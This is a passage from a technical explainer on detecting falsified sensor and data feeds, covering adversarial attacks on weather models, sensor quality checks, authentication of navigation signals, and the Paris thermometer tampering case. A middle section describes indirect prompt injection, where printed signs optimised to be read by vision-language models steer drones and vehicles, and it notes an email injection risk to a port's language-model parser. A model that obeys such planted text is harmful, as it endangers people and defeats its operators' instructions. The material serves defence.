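The other assumption is harder to defend. The researchers changed the grid after assimilation, but someone who controls a satellite can change only its raw observations. Those observations would still have to pass the weather centre's quality control, which compares them with their neighbours and with the expected value, and their effect would have to persist after they were merged with data from other sources. The researchers tested neither step. Imgrund and colleagues reply that their noise test assumes a stronger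 defender than any real centre has, but this is not enough, because quality control checks for different things than the noise test does. Their calculation also starts from the finished grid, which in practice does not exist until after the satellite's data have arrived.

The researchers conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of such models unless they can fully trust their data sources. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that GenCast can predict a false disaster or miss a real one once chosen errors of this size are in the grid. The researchers did not attack a conventional forecasting model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, so the study does not show how much worse the learned one is. A conventional model would also be an insufficient safeguard if the weather service consulted it only when GenCast predicted an extreme. That would help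 against an invented storm, but a hidden one would never trigger the comparison. The researchers report that they had begun to disclose the weakness to the GenCast team.

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (December 2025) found a similar weakness in another model, FourCastNet. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and altered the starting grid. By changing only near-surface temperature, they made a forecast for one day ahead resemble a target state four days later. When they confined the changes to South America, the forecast there shifted but did not match the target, possibly because the model mixes information between regions.

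Arif and colleagues made less subtle changes than those in the GenCast study. They report that the alteration to the temperature field was 0.565 times the size of random noise the model tolerates, but this compares a change in one variable with noise in all twenty. Within the temperature field, the typical change was about 2.5 times as large as the noise (0.565 × √20). They added a penalty to keep the changes smooth but report no detection test. The study is good evidence that GenCast is not the only vulnerable model, but it gives little reason to think an attack on FourCastNet would go unnoticed.

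### Text that a model reads as an instruction

Some newer robots and drones use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes out a decision such as "stop" or "land on the left roof" for a controller to carry out. The model receives its task as text, but it can also read text in the camera image, and nothing in the system reliably separates the operator's words from a stranger's. Someone may therefore be able to give the machine an order by holding up a sign. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection.

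*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on three tasks: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a car deciding how to proceed, and a drone looking for a particular police car. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. The attacker could not see inside the model but knew the task and the operator's instructions, and could try out signs beforehand. The camera worked normally and accurately captured the scene, including the sign.

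Writing an order on a sign often failed, so software searched for wording that worked across many views of a scene, then adjusted features such as the sign's colours. Wording mattered most, but appearance could also matter a lot. In the landing task, a plain black-and-white sign with well-chosen words deceived GPT-4o about a quarter of the time, while the fully adjusted sign did so nearly three quarters of the time.

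Across the tasks, the finished signs succeeded in about half to more than nine tenths of cases, and GPT-4o was usually easier to deceive than InternVL2.5. The signs still worked at least half the time on images that the search had not used. The researchers also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked. GPT-4o output the command to drive on in roughly nine cases out of ten, and InternVL2.5 did so in about half. In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision but then treated the sign as evidence that the way was clear.

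The lower rates overstate the effect of the signs. On the driving task, InternVL2.5 gave the answer the attacker wanted about half the time with a sign present, but it also did so about a third of the time without one. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

The highest success rates came from the police car task, in which the sign was not an order but a false label that put the name of the Santa Cruz police on a civilian car. That might have fooled a person too. The driving task is better evidence that a model can mistake text in a scene for an instruction. In that task, a sign made the software turn left while pedestrians were crossing, even though the software had identified them, and few human drivers would do that because of a sign.

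A car has to obey genuine road signs, so telling its model to ignore all text would not be a good defence. Burbano and colleagues propose filters for suspicious text, further training against malicious signs, and defences with mathematical guarantees, but tested none of them. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection can probably never be ruled out completely.

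The port's arrival notices have the same weakness, because a language model extracts the time from each agent's email. An email could contain a sentence telling the model to give the ship the next free berth. The harm depends on what the surrounding software accepts from the model. If it accepts only a ship's name and a time, the sentence can at worst produce a false arrival time, which the port can compare with the ship's position. If the model can assign berths itself, the sentence could move the ship to the front of the queue.

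## Scoring the quality of each feed

Before combining feeds, a system can filter out some false readings by comparing each one with what the sensor could plausibly report. Weather services and oceanographers have automated such comparisons for decades, mainly to catch broken equipment. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publishes guidelines for automatic weather stations, and a US programme called QARTOD publishes manuals for instruments at sea. Tests that need only the reading run first, then those that need the sensor's recent history, and finally those that need other data.

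### Six checks

The range check rejects impossible values. For air temperature, the WMO guidelines suggest limits of −80 and +60 °C, and a weather service can set narrower ones for each place and month. The rate-of-change check compares a reading with the previous one, and the guidelines treat a jump of more than 3 °C between one-minute readings as suspect. The stuck-value check catches a sensor that has stopped responding, such as a thermometer whose reading varies by less than 0.1 °C in an hour.

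Next, the software compares variables from the same station. The dew point, the temperature at which the air's moisture would start to condense, cannot be higher than the air temperature. A wind vane should not keep turning if the wind gauge beside it reads zero.

The last two checks use outside data. One subtracts a recent forecast from the station's reading. The other predicts the reading from the current readings of nearby stations and their usual differences from this one, then subtracts that prediction. The software divides each residual by its usual standard deviation, so a 2 °C difference counts for more at a station that is normally easy to predict.

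All six need limits wide enough to let ordinary noise through, so they would probably miss changes as small as those that distorted GenCast's forecasts. They work best against large, sudden errors.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

On 15 April 2026, the temperature at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. The reading then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to station data cited in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, and humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. The same thermometer had jumped by about 4 °C on the evening of 6 April. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded matching changes.

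Each jump set that day's highest temperature, which decided bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Winning bets on the two days paid about $34,000.

| Check | Result for the jump on 15 April |
|---|---|
| Permitted range | Pass. 21.9 °C is an unremarkable April temperature in Paris |
| Rate of change | Depends on the interval. The average rise was 0.4 °C a minute, but over ten minutes it was about 4 °C |
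| Stuck value | Pass |
| Agreement between variables | Probably pass. Humidity should fall when air warms |
| Deviation from forecast | Very probably fires. The reading rose 5 °C when the evening was already cooling |
| Deviation from neighbours | Fires |

The result of the rate-of-change check depends heavily on the interval chosen. A steady rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes would pass a limit of 3 °C per minute but fail one of 3 °C per ten minutes. Reports also differ on how fast the temperature rose. Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays a New York Times article, describes an automatic alert on 6 April for a rise of about 3.3 °C within seconds. A jump that fast would have failed the one-minute limit too.

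The check between variables would probably not treat the drop in humidity as an error, even though it looks like further evidence of tampering. Warm air can hold more moisture, so heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding or removing water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60 to 44 per cent. A heater near the instruments would therefore produce consistent temperature and humidity readings. The drop is evidence against a fault in only the thermometer, or somebody altering only the temperature figure, because neither would have changed the humidity.

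Warm, dry air from a collapsing thunderstorm can have the same effect on both instruments, but it usually brings strong gusts and affects a wider area. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that on 6 April other stations showed no similar rise in temperature and no change in wind or humidity.

Comparison with neighbouring stations gives the clearest result. Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d’un scandale crypto* reports about 18 °C at the surrounding stations on 6 April and about 22 °C at the airport. If the airport's difference from their average normally centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C (an invented figure), the reading was four standard deviations too high. A normal distribution would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about once in 16,000 readings. Real weather produces large differences more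 often than that, so an operator should set the limit from the station's own records.

The betting market also served as a forecast. Ta Nea cites the analysis firm Bubblemaps, which found that one trader made 180 times the stake on shares bought shortly before the second jump. That return implies a market probability of only about half a per cent for this outcome.

### Who noticed, and what relied on the reading

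People outside the weather service raised the alarm. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company, had set up the alert that Antena 3 describes. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather at the airport meets set conditions, so he was already watching that station. Members of the weather association Infoclimat flagged both jumps, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Météo-France, the national weather service, then examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. Its spokesman declined to answer further questions, so it is unclear whether the service's automatic checks had flagged the readings.

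Aviation, as well as the bets, depended on this thermometer. Crews use the temperature to calculate take-off distance and rate of climb, and to decide whether to de-ice the aircraft. Controllers use the station's data to choose runways and space out traffic. Hallali warned that an error in these data could be dangerous, but none of the reports describes a flight affected by the two jumps.

The bets were unusually easy to influence because they depended on the day's maximum temperature. An extra 5 °C for one hour raises the day's average by only about 0.2 °C, but it can set the maximum by itself. A system that acts on a daily maximum, or on the first reading above a limit, therefore needs to check that reading with particular care. Polymarket could easily have used the neighbour check, because a bet on the day's temperature can wait an hour for confirmation. The check is less practical for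 a pilot about to take off, who often needs the reading sooner.

Investigators have not publicly established who or what caused the jumps. Météo-France told DL News that it based its complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. Sky TG24's *Francia, ipotesi manomissione sensore meteo per vincere scommesse* (2026) notes that Météo-France did not directly link the tampering to the bets. Weather enthusiasts proposed the popular theory that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer, and the meteorologist Paul Marquis also considers a heating device the most plausible explanation. The sensor would have been easy to reach. Clubic describes a one-metre-high fence beside a public road, with no camera covering the area.

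Boursorama's *La France bloque l'accès depuis son territoire au site de paris* (2026) reports that the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May 2026 and gave it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime. In late August, KultureGeek's *Polymarket saisit la justice pour contester son blocage en France* still described the manipulation as presumed. The complaint alleges interference with an automated data processing system, although whoever did it may not have used a computer.

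Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a thermometer at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. That station may be better protected, but the bets still depend on one instrument, and the switch added no comparison with others.

### From flags to a weight

QARTOD gives each reading one of five flags: pass, not evaluated, suspect or of high interest, fail, and missing. A system can combine several flags into one by keeping the worst. This is simple and cautious, but a reading that one check marks as suspect gets the same flag as a reading that three checks mark as suspect.

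A numerical score can separate the two. Suppose each reading starts with a score of 1, each suspect flag multiplies it by 0.3, and a fail sets it to 0. These factors are invented, and a real system would have to derive them from readings already known to be good or bad. In a Kalman filter, the score can act through R, the variance of the reading. Dividing R by the score makes a doubtful reading count as a less precise one:

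gain = P ÷ (P + R ÷ score)

Suppose the forecast for the airport is 16.5 °C with a variance of 1, and the thermometer's variance is 0.25. If the thermometer reads 21.9 °C, the residual is 5.4 °C.

| Flags | Score | Gain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 1 | 0.80 | 20.8 °C |
| One suspect | 0.3 | 0.55 | 19.4 °C |
| Three suspect | 0.027 | 0.10 | 17.0 °C |
| One fail | 0 | 0 | 16.5 °C |

With one suspect flag, the false reading still raises the estimate by almost 3 °C, and repeated false readings could shift it further, as they did with the anchored tanker.

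Multiplying the factors also treats the flags as independent evidence, which they often are not. The rate-of-change, forecast and neighbour checks all react to the same jump, so three flags do not amount to three times the evidence. A designer can group checks that usually fire together and count only the worst flag in each group.

### Small errors that add up

A steady small bias can pass all six checks at every reading. The cumulative-sum test, often shortened to CUSUM, catches such a bias by keeping a running total of the residuals:

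Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest residual divided by its usual standard deviation, and S starts at 0. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary noise from building up. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. This version detects readings that are too high, and a second sum with the sign of z reversed detects readings that are too low.

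Suppose somebody makes a thermometer read 0.5 °C too high, and its residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Leaving out noise, z is 1 every time. A check that fires at two standard deviations would never notice, but the sum grows by 0.5 with each reading:

| Reading | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 1 | 5.5, alarm |

With ordinary noise added, the alarm also takes about ten readings on average. For the anchored tanker, whose false positions all passed the gate, the sum would exceed 5 at the fourth reading, when the estimate was about 11 m off.

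With these settings and independent noise, the test gives a false alarm about every 900 readings, which is more than one a day for a thermometer that reports every minute. Raising h makes false alarms less frequent but delays the detection of a real bias. The residuals must also come from a prediction that the attacker can't influence. If the software predicts each reading from the sensor's own recent history, it will soon treat the bias as normal, much as the retrained detector at the water plant did.

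An attacker who knows the allowance k can keep z from exceeding it. In this example, a bias of 0.25 °C gives z = 0.5, which the allowance cancels exactly. Random noise would still push the sum over the limit eventually, but an attacker who writes the readings directly can leave the noise out. Catching them would then require a check for readings that vary too little, which is a looser version of the stuck-value check. Whether a lasting error of 0.25 °C matters depends on the decision. It would hardly affect a take-off, but it could decide a bet on the temperature in whole degrees.

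### Reputation

A system can also score a source on its record. In 2002, Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the beta reputation score for rating traders in online markets, and the same formula can rate a sensor or a person who files reports:

score = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

A trial is a report that someone later checked, and a success is one that proved true. Adding 1 to the number of successes and 2 to the number of trials gives a new source a score of one half and prevents a single good report from earning a perfect score.

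A patient attacker can exploit this. After 98 true reports out of 98, the score is 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99. If the next report is a detected lie, the score drops to 99 ÷ 101, or 0.98. The score falls below one half only after 99 detected lies. An undetected lie counts as a success and raises the score.

One remedy is to give older reports less weight. In the last column below, the software multiplies the earlier counts of successes and trials by 0.9 before adding each new report, so the score mostly reflects the last ten or so reports.

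| Record | Plain score | Score with fading |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 98 true reports | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Then 1 detected lie | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Then 5 detected lies | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Then 7 detected lies | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Fading also lets a source regain trust faster. After the seven false reports, twenty true ones raise the score to 0.86. An attacker with a low score may not need to rebuild it, because a new account starts at 0.5. That makes reputation a weak defence for services such as Waze, where the researchers could create simulated devices in large numbers. In AIS, anyone can transmit another ship's identity number, so an attacker can also exploit that ship's good reputation or damage it.

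The formula weights every report equally, so an attacker can build up a good record with true reports that do the attacker no harm, then lie once when it is advantageous. Frequent readings can also hide a short anomaly in the score. The Paris thermometer reports every minute, and Sky TG24 describes each anomaly as lasting about an hour. If every reading counted as a trial, a year with 120 false readings and no other errors would leave a score of 0.9998. That score may be fair, since the thermometer could have correctly measured the warm air around it on both evenings.

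A good record is also weak evidence of whether somebody has a reason to falsify the next reading. In the Paris case, the Straits Times article reports that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume, which was a separate sign of such a reason. A system with information about what depends on a reading could require more evidence when the stakes rise, whatever the source's record.

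### Quality fields that the sender fills in

Some feeds include their own quality scores. Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and altitude over Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), the aviation counterpart of AIS. The message also includes integrity values that describe how far the position can be trusted. One gives a radius around the reported position within which the aircraft should be, and another gives the probability that the aircraft is outside that radius without any warning. Where US rules require ADS-B, the radius must be under 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 m) and the probability no more than one in ten million per flight hour.

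The quality values in ADS-B messages are useful when the sender is honest and its equipment can detect its own faults. If jamming weakens the satellite signals, the aircraft's position estimate becomes less certain and the broadcast integrity value drops. Researchers use these drops to map GPS interference. But ADS-B messages carry no authentication, so somebody who invents an aircraft can send the best quality values with the false position. If 95 per cent of genuine messages and all forged ones carry top values, a top value has a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, in favour of forgery, so the field barely helps to distinguish them.

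An aircraft can also broadcast a high integrity value for a false position when no one on board has tampered with the data. A GNSS receiver estimates its integrity partly by testing whether the satellite signals agree with one another. If an attacker forges a whole set of signals that agree, the receiver may compute a false position and assign it high integrity, and the aircraft then broadcasts both.

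A safer rule is to let a self-reported value lower a feed's weight but never raise it above what the system's own checks support. An attacker could still make the system discount a genuine track by forging a message with a real aircraft's identity and poor integrity values. When reported quality suddenly falls, the system should therefore check other data before it stops tracking the aircraft.

### Genuine extremes

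Tight checks reject real events as well as false ones. On 22 January 1943, a warm wind raised the temperature at Spearfish, South Dakota, from −20 to 7 °C in two minutes. This rise was far steeper than the one in Paris, and any of the rate limits above would have flagged it. Checks based on past data are most likely to be wrong about the rarest weather, which is often what people most need to know about.

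The imaginary port's wind gauge has this problem. If a squall arrives from the sea, the wind on the breakwater may rise from 8 to 45 knots within minutes, before any inland gauge registers it. The rate-of-change, forecast and neighbour checks could all flag a correct reading. If the software then discarded that reading, the harbour would stay open, which is also what an attacker trying to hide the squall would want.

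Widening the limits would let more false readings through, so it is better to flag unusual readings and decide separately whether to discard them. QARTOD's label "suspect or of high interest" allows for this, since it covers both a broken sensor and a remarkable event. In the early 1980s, NASA's software flagged very low ozone readings over Antarctica as probable errors. The readings were real, and in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported the same ozone loss from ground measurements. NASA had kept the flagged values, so its scientists could use them to map the ozone hole.

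## Recording and verifying where the data came from

Plausibility checks cannot catch a false reading that fits the weather. A system can also require evidence showing who sent the reading, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether it is current. The false AIS track of HMS *Defender* fails the first of these checks, the doctored satellite image of the US radar fails the second, and the readings that Stuxnet played back to the operators at Natanz fail only the third.

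### Signatures, freshness, logs and attestation

A hash function condenses data of any length into a short string, called a hash. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash completely, and in practice nobody can construct different data with the same hash. Anyone who keeps a file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes how an attacker could poison image collections used to train AI. Some of these collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. Anyone who buys those domains can replace the images. For one collection, buying enough domains to poison it could cost as little as $60. The guidance recommends that whoever compiles the list attach a hash of each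 image, and that users discard any download that does not match its hash.

A hash does not show who produced the data, because a forger can also hash forged data. The sender can show this by computing a digital signature from the hash with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If it is valid, the holder of the private key signed exactly these data.

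A message authentication code, or tag, serves a similar purpose to a digital signature but uses one secret key that the sender and receiver share. Tags are shorter and quicker to compute than signatures, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge one.

To stop replay, the receiver needs a way to check that a signed message is new. If the sender numbers its messages, the receiver can reject any number it has already seen. If the sender adds the time, the receiver can also reject a message that an attacker delayed, provided both clocks are right. The signature must cover the number or time, or an attacker can change it. Where the link runs both ways, the receiver can send a random number and require the sensor to sign it together with the next reading. At Natanz, any of these methods would have worked only if the sensors themselves had signed their readings, because the malicious program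 could have used any key stored on the control equipment.

A hash-linked log protects records after they arrive. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the links, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party.

Attestation checks which software a sensor started with. A protected chip in the sensor hashes the software as it starts, then signs the hash together with a random number from the verifying system. That system compares the hash with its list of approved versions. A match shows that the sensor started with approved software, which may still have flaws.

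### How Galileo authenticates its navigation messages

Each Galileo satellite broadcasts a navigation message that gives its orbit and clock corrections. The receiver combines this message with its own measurement of the signal's travel time to work out its distance from the satellite. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver verify the message.

Neither an ordinary signature nor an ordinary tag suits this job. The signal has room for only 40 bits of authentication data every two seconds. A common 512-bit signature would fill that space for about 26 seconds, and a single lost fragment would spoil it. A tag can be much shorter, but every receiver in the world would need the secret key, and anyone who extracted it from one receiver could forge messages for all the others. OSNMA uses a protocol called TESLA, which keeps each key secret only until receivers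 have stored the tag:

1. From 12:00:00, a satellite broadcasts its navigation data for 30 seconds, and the receiver stores them.
2. From 12:00:30, the satellite broadcasts a 40-bit tag computed from those data and a secret key. The receiver stores the tag but cannot check it yet.
3. From 12:01:00, the satellite discloses the key.
4. The receiver checks that the key belongs to Galileo's chain of keys.
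5. The receiver computes the tag itself from the stored data and the key. If the two tags match, it accepts the data as genuine.

Galileo's operator prepares the chain in advance. It picks a random final key and hashes it over and over until it reaches a root key, K₀:

Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁)

The satellites then use the keys in the opposite order, starting with K₁. A receiver that has verified K₅ can check K₆ by hashing it once and comparing the result with K₅, but nobody can compute K₆ from K₅. If the receiver missed K₆, it can check K₇ by hashing it twice and comparing the result with K₅. *A Lightweight Post-Quantum Authentication Framework for 5G Base Station Bootstrapping* (2026) explains that this tolerance of lost messages is a general property of TESLA. The root key carries an ordinary digital signature, which the receiver checks with Galileo's public key.

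Until the key is published in step 3, an attacker who wants to alter the data has to guess the tag, with a one in 2⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) chance of success. Once the key is public, anyone can compute a valid tag for any data. The receiver must therefore know that the data and the tag arrived before then, which requires a clock that it did not set from the signals it is checking.

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* gives the permitted clock error as 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the mode. The mode with the 300-second limit uses keys that the satellites disclose several minutes later. A quartz clock that runs 20 parts per million fast or slow is off by 30 seconds after 17 days. *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers* (2025) examines this problem in vehicles, whose clocks must stay within the limit between workshop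 visits.

Attackers can also target the receiver's clock. In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the receiver tests only whether its own clock agrees with the time in the signal. An attacker who can falsify both can make them agree while both are wrong. In their experiments, two commercial receivers and two software-based ones accepted false positions as authenticated once their clocks had been set back. The attack works without breaking the cryptography, but it requires a clock that outsiders can change, for example through an internet time service that does not authenticate its replies. The inventory of feeds therefore needs a separate entry for the receiver's time source.

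### What OSNMA protects today

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a smart tachograph (a device that records driving times and positions) with OSNMA. Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels. Older receivers ignore the authentication data, so they work as before but gain no protection.

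OSNMA's biggest gap is that it does not authenticate the signal's travel time. In meaconing, somebody picks up genuine signals in one place and immediately rebroadcasts them in another, so every message and tag is still genuine. A receiver that follows the rebroadcast computes the position of the antenna that first picked up the signals, because the extra delay is the same for every satellite and looks like an error in the receiver's own clock. The clock test does not catch this because it allows 30 seconds, and the rebroadcast may add only microseconds. It does reject signals recorded an hour earlier, as long as the receiver's clock is right.

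In a subtler attack, someone reads each genuine symbol as it arrives and builds it into a false signal almost immediately. *Assessment of a Low Power Offset BPSK Component for Spreading Code Authentication* concludes that message authentication cannot detect this either. Both attacks are harder than forging an unauthenticated signal. *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* (2021), a note from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, adds that receivers can use the unpredictable OSNMA bits for some protection against replay.

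Fernandez-Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, a presentation for the European Commission, warns that a position computed from authentic data "can also be spoofed", though he considers this very complicated when the receiver runs other checks. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) rules out safety-critical use unless certified systems supplement the service. It also specifies that OSNMA authenticates messages from satellites with the status "unhealthy". A receiver that checked the authentication tag but not the health status would therefore accept a genuine message from a satellite it should not use.

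A second service, the Signal Authentication Service, should close part of the gap by authenticating the distance measurement. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that internal tests began on 3 December 2025. Fernandez-Hernandez's timeline places both the initial service and the authentication of GPS messages after 2027. Neither service will help against a thief who feeds false coordinates into a freight company's tracking account.

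### Ships and aircraft

AIS and ADS-B have nothing comparable in ordinary use. One obstacle is that their messages are too short to hold a signature. A 512-bit signature is about three times as long as an AIS position report (168 bits) and nine times as long as the data field of an ADS-B message (56 bits). Galileo's designers could use spare fields in an existing message, but ships and aircraft would have to send extra messages on channels that are already crowded near large ports and airports.

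Researchers have proposed ways around this, several of them based on TESLA. Paul Berthier and colleagues suggested a version for ADS-B in 2017, and Savio Sciancalepore and colleagues later designed Auth-AIS, which adds authentication that existing AIS receivers can ignore. The planned successor to AIS, the VHF Data Exchange System, has more capacity and could carry signatures. None of these is yet in use for everyday broadcasts.

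Managing the keys is probably the harder obstacle. Galileo has one operator and one key chain, but authenticated AIS would need a key for every ship, issued by authorities in well over a hundred countries, and a way to cancel the key when a ship changes its name, flag or owner. Authentication would stop an outsider from faking HMS *Defender*'s position off Crimea, but the crew of the *Tulip* could still have broadcast a false route signed with the ship's valid key.

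### Credentials for images

For photographs and video, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a signed record to the file. The record can include which device made the image, when, and whether AI was involved, and it contains a hash that ties the record to the image. An editing program adds a second record that refers to the first, so a reader can trace the image's edits.

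The reliability of these content credentials depends on the device that signs them. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its credential service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image that another camera had taken. Even a camera without such a flaw will sign a photograph of a fake image shown on a screen. The NSA guidance recommends content credentials but warns that they cannot by themselves show whether an image is "true".

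Missing credentials are weak evidence that an image is fake, because most cameras do not produce them and many websites strip them from uploaded files. A newspaper that refused every image without credentials would have excluded the AI-generated pictures from SalamPix, along with most of the genuine photographs from the war. A buyer of satellite images can more easily insist on credentials, because there are few suppliers and a contract can require each of them to sign its images.

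### The lineage record

Signatures cover single messages, but a system's conclusion usually rests on data that several programs have converted, averaged or summarised. A lineage record keeps track of those steps. It should hold at least the source, the times, each transformation and the upstream suppliers. Here is one for an arrival notice at the imaginary port:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Email from the ship's agent |
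| Sent / received | 3 March, 09:12 / 09:13 UTC |
| Original | Stored unchanged, with its hash |
| Authentication | Sender's domain: valid. Arrival time: none |
| Transformation 1 | Language model, version 4, extracted "18:00 local" |
| Transformation 2 | Time converter, version 2, changed it to 17:00 UTC |
| Upstream suppliers | Ship-tracking website, which uses AIS (agent's statement, unverified) |
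| Used in | Berth plan 118 |
| Previous record | Hash of the previous record |

If the ship arrives an hour late, an operator can see whether the agent, the language model or the time converter introduced the error. The upstream entry also helps later in finding sources that share a supplier, but it is the weakest part of the record because it depends on what the agent chose to disclose, and the log can preserve false statements too.

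The NSA guidance similarly recommends a signed, append-only log of changes. Whoever makes a change should sign it, and every lasting alteration should be stored as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the data.

Lineage is most useful after somebody discovers that a feed was false, because the operator can then find every decision and training example that came from it. In the simulated attack on the water plant's detector, a lineage record would have let the operator remove the poisoned readings and retrain from an earlier date, but the operator would still have needed some other reason to suspect them. Under the guidance's rule of thumb, gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack, but the water plant attack would have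 looked like drift.

### Authentic but false

If a private key has never left a thermometer, a valid signature shows that this thermometer reported 21.9 °C. It does not show that the air was at 21.9 °C. If someone heated the sensor at the Paris airport, it would have signed the false temperature, and attestation would have found the approved software running. How much signing at the sensor helps depends on where the false data enter:

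| Entry point | Effect of signing at the sensor |
|---|---|
| Physical stimulus | None. The sensor signs what it measured |
| Forged signal | None. A GNSS receiver signs the false position it has computed |
| Unauthenticated message | Stops outsiders, but not a sender who lies |
| Altered or replayed data | Stops both, if the signed part includes a time or number |
| Fake contributors | Helps only if keys are hard to obtain |

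Signing protects readings in transit but doesn't stop tampering at the sensor. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 false readings come from tampering in transit and 40 from tampering at the sensor. Perfect signatures would remove the 60, but the other 40 would carry valid signatures. Giving signed readings extra weight would make those 40 more effective. A valid signature removes only one reason for doubt, so the quality score should still depend on the other checks.

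### Keys, old equipment and unsigned data

Each sensor should have its own signing key, stored in hardware that resists extraction. If a manufacturer puts the same key in a whole product line, an attacker who extracts it from one unit can forge readings from all of them. The operator also needs a way to revoke a stolen key, and trustworthy timestamps to identify records signed before the theft.

Receivers also need to protect the public keys they store. An attacker who replaces Galileo's public key in a receiver with their own can sign false messages that the receiver will accept. Public keys also change. According to the European Union's service definition, receivers can get new ones from the satellites, but they check them against another stored value that should last more than ten years. A weather mast or a ship may serve longer than that, so a buyer should ask how the equipment will accept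 new keys. The buyer should also ask how it will accept new signature methods, because the NSA guidance already recommends methods that would withstand quantum computers.

Many older sensors cannot sign their readings. The usual remedy is a small computer beside the sensor that signs each reading as it arrives. This protects the data from that computer onwards but not on the cable from the sensor, so the lineage record should include where signing begins. For the wind gauge on the breakwater, a signing computer at the foot of the mast would protect the mobile link and the weather service's systems, while one in the weather service's office would leave the mobile link unprotected.

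Some feeds will stay unsigned for years, and the port cannot reject them all, because it needs AIS to identify the ships on its radar. How strongly the lack of a valid signature suggests forgery depends on how often genuine messages lack one too. Suppose a weather station signs every reading, and one genuine reading in 1,000 arrives with a damaged signature. Forged readings never have a valid signature, so the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000, in favour of forgery. For AIS the ratio is 1, because genuine messages are unsigned too. The weather station's ratio also falls to 1 if its certificate expires, because every genuine reading then fails the check. An operator who has seen that happen may be tempted to let the software accept readings whenever verification fails, which would make the signatures useless.

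An attacker can exploit this kind of fallback by jamming the signed feed until the system switches to an unsigned one. The system should therefore be allowed to do less while it relies on unsigned data. For instance, the port could keep showing AIS positions on the controllers' screens but require a person to approve each tug before it leaves.

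## Comparing sources that measure the same quantity

The port's AIS feed carries no signatures, but the port also has a radar that measures where each ship is. If the two positions differ by more than their normal errors can explain, at least one of them is wrong. To test for this, the software divides the difference by its usual spread:

scaled difference = (AIS position − radar position) ÷ √(AIS variance + radar variance)

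This check resembles the gate in a Kalman filter, but it compares two readings with each other instead of one reading with a prediction. Adding the variances is correct only if the two sources' errors are independent.

Suppose AIS puts a tanker 2,000 m from the breakwater and the radar puts it at 2,060 m, with standard deviations of 10 and 25 m. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 27 m, so the scaled difference is 2.2, ignoring its sign. Whether that should raise an alarm depends partly on how often the port runs the test. With 20 ships and one comparison every ten seconds, it makes 172,800 comparisons a day. For normally distributed errors, the choice looks like this:

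| Limit | False alarms | False shift that half the comparisons detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 7,900 a day | 54 m |
| 3 | About 470 a day | 81 m |
| 5 | About one in ten days | 135 m |

A limit of 5 would suit the tug scheduler, because a tug's crew can see a tanker 135 m from where they expected it, but it would be too loose for collision warnings. The last false alarm figure is probably too low, because large errors are more common in practice.

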